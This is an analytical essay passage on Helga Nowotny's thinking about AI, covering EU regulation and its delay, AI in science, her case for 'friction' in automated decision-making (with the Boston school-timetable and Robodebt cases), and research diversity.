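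The EU has begun to address that shortage. Besides the planned gigafactories, it had set up 19 smaller "AI factories" by late 2025. Tarkowski and Sieker want the EU's new Frontier AI Initiative to provide computing power for open-source AI, so that researchers and public institutions don't depend on foreign cloud companies. *The role of universities in the European Union's ambitions for AI* (2025), a response to a European Commission consultation, asks for data and skills as well as computing power.

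Nowotny's third recommendation is for research that draws on citizens' experience to study social effects of AI that large corporations are unlikely to investigate. It is probably her cheapest proposal and the hardest to argue against, because a company has little reason to pay for a study that might show its chatbot makes teenagers lonelier.

Nowotny did not estimate what any of this would cost, and the policy brief shows how hard it may be to fund. She writes that when something urgent comes up during the EU's seven-year budget, the money increasingly comes out of research, because sectors such as agriculture have fixed sums. She also doubts that good intentions are enough. According to the academy report, digital humanism has a chance only if a robust institution supports it, and Nowotny put the question "Can digital humanism save us?" on one of her slides at a conference of the movement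 that November.

### Europe's law and its delay

Nowotny also relies on law. In their March 2023 lecture, Nowotny and Metakides listed ways to prevent another "winner takes it all" market: data protection, the EU's rules for large platforms, antitrust cases and the AI Act, which was then still a draft. That July the Digital Humanism Initiative called for removing or reforming legal shields such as Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The initiative also promised to organise citizens' assemblies on generative AI.

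By January 2024, EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Nowotny wrote in the policy brief that the EU had taken the lead, while the US held back for fear of harming innovation and the Communist Party set the terms in China. She thought there might be a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because that is easier than building separate products. But she warned that much would depend on implementation, which would not fully begin until 2026.

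The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the EU AI Act's main protections, the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk category includes programs that score borrowers and rank job applicants, the kind of AI Nowotny was writing about in 2021.

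In the foreword, Nowotny compared law and technology to Achilles and the tortoise, the paradox in which the pursuer never catches up. The comparison doesn't fit this delay well, because European lawmakers had already written the rules and then chose to postpone them. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, with effect from 2 December, about four months after the amendment came into force. Lawmakers can evidently move fast when the harm is obvious and few respectable companies object. Nowotny suggests that AI may need entirely new institutions. These would help only if they could resist the pressure that led to the postponement, and she hasn't described them in enough detail to judge whether they could.

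Many European business people would say the delay was overdue. They believe that Europeans invent things, Americans turn them into large companies, and EU rules then burden the small European firms that remain the most. The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models can't have done much to cause Europe's low count of two models out of 33, though it seems to support their view, because those duties began only in August 2025, two months after the count. Older rules such as data protection may have contributed, and the prospect of new rules may have deterred investors. A shortage of capital and computing power is at least as likely an explanation.

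In *Bringing back friction*, Nowotny accepts the business argument that overregulation stifles innovation, but she adds that too little regulation is likely to cause social harm. She gives no test for telling which of the two Europe has. She has a better answer to the objection that public laboratories can never match private spending, because her proposals don't require them to. Researchers can pursue neglected ideas or study social effects on modest budgets and still do useful work. Checking the safety of the largest models is harder, but Europe could require companies to open them to independent researchers, as it did with platform data. That would cost far less than building rival models.

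### Rivals or partners

In October 2025 Nowotny wrote that Big Tech "has reached the point of rivaling the power of the state". Taken literally, that is too strong, since no AI company can tax or imprison people. In 2026, though, the US government often negotiated with AI companies when it might have given them orders. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadline put into effect commitments the companies had made voluntarily.

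A dispute over cryptography also supports her claim. OpenAI and Anthropic had used their AI systems to find cryptographic weaknesses and had told the government about them. The National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause such research, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg (2026) in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. In their *Joint statement* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they announced no pause. The state was learning from private companies about a matter of national security and asking for their cooperation. Congress could still compel them by law, so the companies' advantage is in knowledge, not legal power.

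Elsewhere the two sides are moving closer together. According to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), the Trump administration was considering taking equity stakes in AI laboratories. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the European Commission, thought the EU was unlikely to do the same. Later in her essay, Nowotny warns of a "seemingly frictionless merger between AI platforms and governments". That phrase describes government stakes in AI laboratories better than rivalry does.

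Nowotny relies on governments to restrain the companies, so a merger between the two would be worse for her programme than a rivalry. A government that owns part of a company profits when the company grows. She also wants independent researchers to help monitor how regulation works in practice. But universities themselves increasingly depend on a few large technology companies. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, describes this dependence as a threat to academic freedom.

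## AI in research and public decisions, and her case for friction

Nowotny's October 2025 essay *Bringing back friction* is mostly about how people work together, with a few lines on existential risk and private funding. She asks what happens when a way of working that has made research much faster moves from the laboratory into companies and public offices. She expects it to meet friction there, meaning disagreement, delay and resistance, and thinks societies shouldn't try to remove all of this friction.

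### What made AlphaFold2 work

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take an entire PhD. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, and has done so for about 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

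Nowotny attributes AlphaFold2's success to the conditions in DeepMind's laboratory. The problem was well defined and had top priority. The training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public database that thousands of scientists had filled over many years. The team combined statisticians, structural biologists, computational chemists and software engineers, had ample computing power, and didn't mind working with a black box. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's folded shape but doesn't show how the chain folds into it.

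Computing power probably mattered less than she suggests. DeepMind said the final training run took the equivalent of one or two hundred graphics chips for a few weeks, though the failed attempts before it must have used much more. The problem was "well defined" in practice because everyone accepted the same test. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. A biologist and a programmer can then agree on how close a prediction came, even if neither understands the other's work.

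The essay distinguishes two kinds of interdisciplinarity. In AI interdisciplinarity, someone sets the goal in advance and software combines knowledge from different fields, so the experts don't have to learn each other's language. In humanistic interdisciplinarity, people have to explain themselves to one another, which slows them down and makes them reconsider what they want to achieve. AI interdisciplinarity skips what Nowotny, in her German memoir *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* (2026), describes as often the biggest obstacle for interdisciplinary teams: finding a research question that everyone can contribute to and identify with.

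AlphaFold2 is an odd example of friction, because its team worked closely together. Nowotny also mentions a better example, in which AI agents assigned to different disciplines hold "team meetings" under a human researcher. In Stanford's Virtual Lab, the best-known system of this kind, the agents all ran on the same language model with different instructions. One was assigned to criticise the others, evidently because the designers thought some disagreement was useful. But the critic was likely to share the other agents' blind spots, because it had the same training.

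### When people dispute the goal

Nowotny writes that many problems outside the laboratory are ill-defined or "wicked". People disagree about what the problem is, or whether there is one, and some have an interest in leaving it unsolved.

Boston's schools had both kinds of problem in 2017. Researchers at MIT wrote software that planned the school bus routes with 50 fewer buses, saving about $5 million a year. The team then used its methods to work out new school starting times. Doctors recommend that teenagers start later, but the buses make several trips each morning, so other children would have to start earlier, some at 7:15. The school committee approved the plan in December, but parents protested and the city dropped it within weeks. The software could find a low-cost timetable for any ranking of teenagers' sleep, parents' working hours and cost, but it couldn't determine which ranking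 was right. It was a conventional optimisation program, but a more intelligent one would have met the same objections from parents.

The case is awkward for Nowotny too, because the protest gave parents a say but also preserved a timetable that made teenagers get up too early. Delay tends to benefit people who are content with things as they are. She concedes that too much friction does harm, but she doesn't discuss who benefits from it.

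She fears that businesses and public institutions will use AI to avoid such quarrels. Because AI can summarise many perspectives and draws on more information than any person has, people may treat it as "the ultimate and only objective arbiter". She compares this arbiter to the Leviathan, to which people transfer their agency. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people who would otherwise fight each other give up the right to judge for themselves and obey a sovereign. Nowotny had already titled a section of *In AI We Trust* "The enduring lure of the Leviathan".

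The comparison fits in that people hand over their judgement, but Hobbes's sovereign ends disputes because his word is final, whether or not he is right. Nowotny's AI arbiter has authority only because people assume that it knows better. Knowing more would not have settled how Boston's parents should weigh a teenager's sleep against a six-year-old's. The arbiter also depends on an agency to adopt and enforce its recommendation, and citizens can sue that agency or vote out the politicians responsible for it.

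### An appeal and a paper form

Nowotny wants people to be able to appeal to human judgement. She warns that the more automated a system becomes, the more likely its owners are to automate appeals too. Her warning is plausible because more decisions bring more appeals. If an office decides 10,000 cases a year and 5% of people appeal, its staff must hear 500 appeals. If a program lets the office decide 200,000 cases, the same rate produces 10,000 appeals, and having staff hear them all could use up much of the money the program saved.

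Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government used from 2016 to reclaim welfare payments, shows what a human hearing can add. The program took a person's annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job, earned nothing more and claimed benefits. The program would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year and calculate that she had been overpaid. A second program using the same average would confirm the debt, but a person who looked at her payslips would see the mistake.

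In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled that these averages couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his decisions, but it kept using the method until late 2019, when it was about to lose in court. The hearings helped people who appealed but did little for the hundreds of thousands who didn't. Delay protects those who do appeal only if the agency has to wait for the result before it collects. Otherwise, they go without the money until the appeal is decided.

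Now suppose the same agency makes the woman post a paper form every year to confirm her date of birth, which it already knows. Nothing she writes can change her entitlement, but if she forgets the form, her payments stop. The form slows her down just as the appeal slows down the agency.

Both are friction if the word means anything that slows people down through disagreement, delay or resistance. Nowotny also says that friction makes creativity and cooperation possible. That is plausible for some friction, but it can't be part of the definition. If it were, the form would not count as friction, and her thesis would be true by definition.

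Nowotny argues from physics that nothing can move unless it has something to push off from. This is true of a tyre on a road, but engineers also oil the axle to reduce friction. They know where a car needs friction because they know what each part is for. Nowotny comes closest to distinguishing where friction is needed when she cites the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who wrote that the challenge is to have the right amount of friction for the right application in the right context, but she doesn't say how to find that amount.

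Her remark that friction makes people reconsider their shared goals suggests a test. A delay is useful if it gives someone with relevant knowledge or a stake in the outcome a real chance to change it, and if that chance is worth the wait. The appeal meets this test, but the form does not. An agency could estimate the benefit of appeals from the share of decisions that reviewers overturn and the harm they prevent. In a dispute like Boston's, people disagree about what counts as harm, so the test can justify a hearing without settling how long it should last.

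Nowotny learned early that having a person at the hearing does not guarantee a good decision. Her English memoir, *Future Needs Wisdom*, describes her three years at Vienna's Institute of Criminology, where she worked on a study of how differently Austrian courts sentenced people for the same offences. She used statistics to identify the harshest and most lenient judges. She also read the psychiatric experts' reports that judges tended to rely on, and was appalled by what she called their "irresponsible cold gaze". In her view, the experts mostly followed their prejudices and passed them off as scientific objectivity. She now fears much the same from algorithms. So an appeal also needs reviewers who look at the evidence afresh and give reasons that someone else can challenge.

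### Whether AI is replacing researchers

Nowotny wrote in the same essay that, despite the hype about an "AI scientist", AI would not replace human researchers in the foreseeable future. A year is a short time in which to test that prediction, but a lot happened in 2026.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder (2026) in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

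In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect all the points in a network, such as villages that need power lines. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for one like it for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and said they had verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

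Both problems were well defined and had answers that people or software could check, so the results fit her distinction between well-defined and ill-defined problems. But they count against her conclusion that AI is a "co-working" member of the research team while the creative spark belongs to people. In the work on spanning trees, the model had the ideas and people did the checking, although people had posed the problem long before. A problem can have a clear goal and still take great originality to solve, which Nowotny's contrast between solving set problems and exploring the unknown hardly allows for.

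Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, give her better support. They surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Nowotny had said that AI's predictions need careful validation in experiments. But this finding isn't really about ill-defined problems, since a drug test on mice can have a clear goal and still take months because researchers have to observe the mice over that time.

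The best evidence for her distinction comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

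Progress in mathematics evidently didn't carry over to this kind of judgement. But humans would also disagree with the expert labels nearly a quarter of the time, so a model may lose points for a defensible choice. The test also covers only one field. Its results give Nowotny a good reason to keep people in charge of choosing research for now, but they don't show how long "the foreseeable future" will last.

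Her prediction also leaves open how many researchers will be needed. She shares the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that companies should use AI to extend workers' abilities instead of replacing them. But a tool that extends one researcher's abilities may let a laboratory manage with two fewer people, even if the profession as a whole survives.

### Measuring whether AI research is narrowing

Nowotny also worries about "epistemic digital monocultures", in which everyone relies on the same few methods. She argues from evolution that diversity makes a system adaptable and keeps it from getting stuck with a mediocre solution. She and the complexity scientist Stefan Thurner lead a project on epistemic diversity at Vienna's Complexity Science Hub to find out whether AI research itself is narrowing. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Mapping the Evolution of AI* (2026), the team will use publications,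 citations, patents and funding records to map 75 years of the field. They will use language-processing models to compare the concepts in these documents, and will trace how ideas branched and mixed using networks like those biologists use to study evolution.

The foundation slightly overstates the gap when it says the evidence to decide whether the narrowing is real is still missing. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) had already measured the field's thematic diversity and found that it had stagnated in recent years and that research involving companies was less diverse than academic research. But the study predates ChatGPT, and the Vienna project covers a much longer period.

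The answer will depend heavily on what the team counts as one approach. A common measure of diversity squares each approach's share of the papers, adds up the squares and divides one by the total. If 80% of papers use one approach and ten others have 2% each, the result is about 1.6, so the field is less diverse than one with two equally popular approaches. If the team instead splits the 80% into four approaches with 20% each, the same papers give a result of about 6.1. Experts have to argue about questions like whether two uses of a transformer, the design behind today's language models, are one idea or two.

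Even a reliable measure would not show whether narrowing is harmful, since researchers may abandon an approach because it doesn't work. But Luc Steels, one of the project's partners, argues that ideas in AI can disappear and become relevant again decades later, according to a summary by VUB, a university in Brussels. Neural networks are an example. His argument supports keeping some neglected research alive, but it doesn't show which. *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), a book with NOMIS funding for work on epistemic diversity, already describes the field's diversity as increasingly fragile, so the Vienna team will have to be open to evidence that it isn't.

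### Wisdom and education

Nowotny advises individuals to become wise, and in recent years she has tried to explain what that involves. In a 2023 keynote in Krems, Austria, she called for people to train for uncertainty. According to the University for Continuing Education Krems, she distinguished uncertainty from risk. A roulette player faces risk because the odds are known. Epidemiologists expected a pandemic but couldn't say when it would come, which is closer to uncertainty. Predictive algorithms are much better suited to risk than to uncertainty.

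Her advice sounded different in Hong Kong in January 2025. In an interview for the Chinese University of Hong Kong's newsletter, she said that the world is full of probabilities and that acting on them is better than being afraid (CUHK, *Embracing a world of uncertainty*, 2025). The two pieces of advice are compatible if people use probabilities where they have good ones and otherwise prepare for several outcomes. For example, a hospital can stock masks without knowing when the next pandemic will come. Her advice would have been more useful to teachers if she had said how students can learn to tell when probabilities are good enough to use.

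Nowotny has been hopeful but vague about schools. At the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in February 2024, she said that "we must trust our children to use common sense and wisdom" while technology educates and assists them. AIMS South Africa's *The illusion of control Wisdom and regulation of AI* (2024) also reports that the panel expected AI to provide every child with a personal tutor, but wanted more emphasis on critical thinking. Her idea of friction would help a teacher decide whether to allow a chatbot for homework more than her call to trust children does. A teacher could reasonably forbid AI for a first draft, because struggling with the draft teaches a student to form an argument, but allow it for formatting the bibliography, because doing that by hand teaches very little.

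The first chapter of Nowotny's German memoir opens with the Epic of Gilgamesh, which she reread while writing *In AI We Trust*. Gilgamesh is a king who seeks immortality and returns home without it. In an October 2025 lecture in Vienna, announced by the international research institute IIASA, she linked him to the immortality fantasies of some Silicon Valley executives. In her account, wisdom includes accepting that some things are beyond our control.

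Nowotny praises slowness, but her website lists an interview in the weekly DIE ZEIT under a headline that translates as "It is important not to wait until you know everything clearly and for certain." This is a useful limit on her case for friction, because officials who put off a decision until every expert agrees also create friction, and during a pandemic that can kill people.

Nowotny continued to speak about AI in research in 2026. Her list of lectures includes a talk called "The Use of AI in Science and Its Impact" at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting in June. In February she said in the Complexity Science Hub interview *Wisdom is what our future needs* (2026) that wisdom means looking at knowledge from different perspectives and being prepared for unexpected change. She also wants more "competent rebels", young people who question accepted ideas but have solid evidence and know the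 rules of the game.

The ability to recognise a good question may become harder to acquire. Nowotny writes in the German memoir that young researchers struggle to define a good question of their own unless they work on one set by a supervisor. Supervisors tend to give beginners well-defined problems, which AI is now very good at solving. If laboratories give those problems to a model because it is faster, beginners will lose the practice that taught earlier researchers this skill. Nowotny recommends giving young researchers more freedom to experiment and learn from their mistakes. Laboratories would have to let them spend months on problems that a model could solve in an afternoon.
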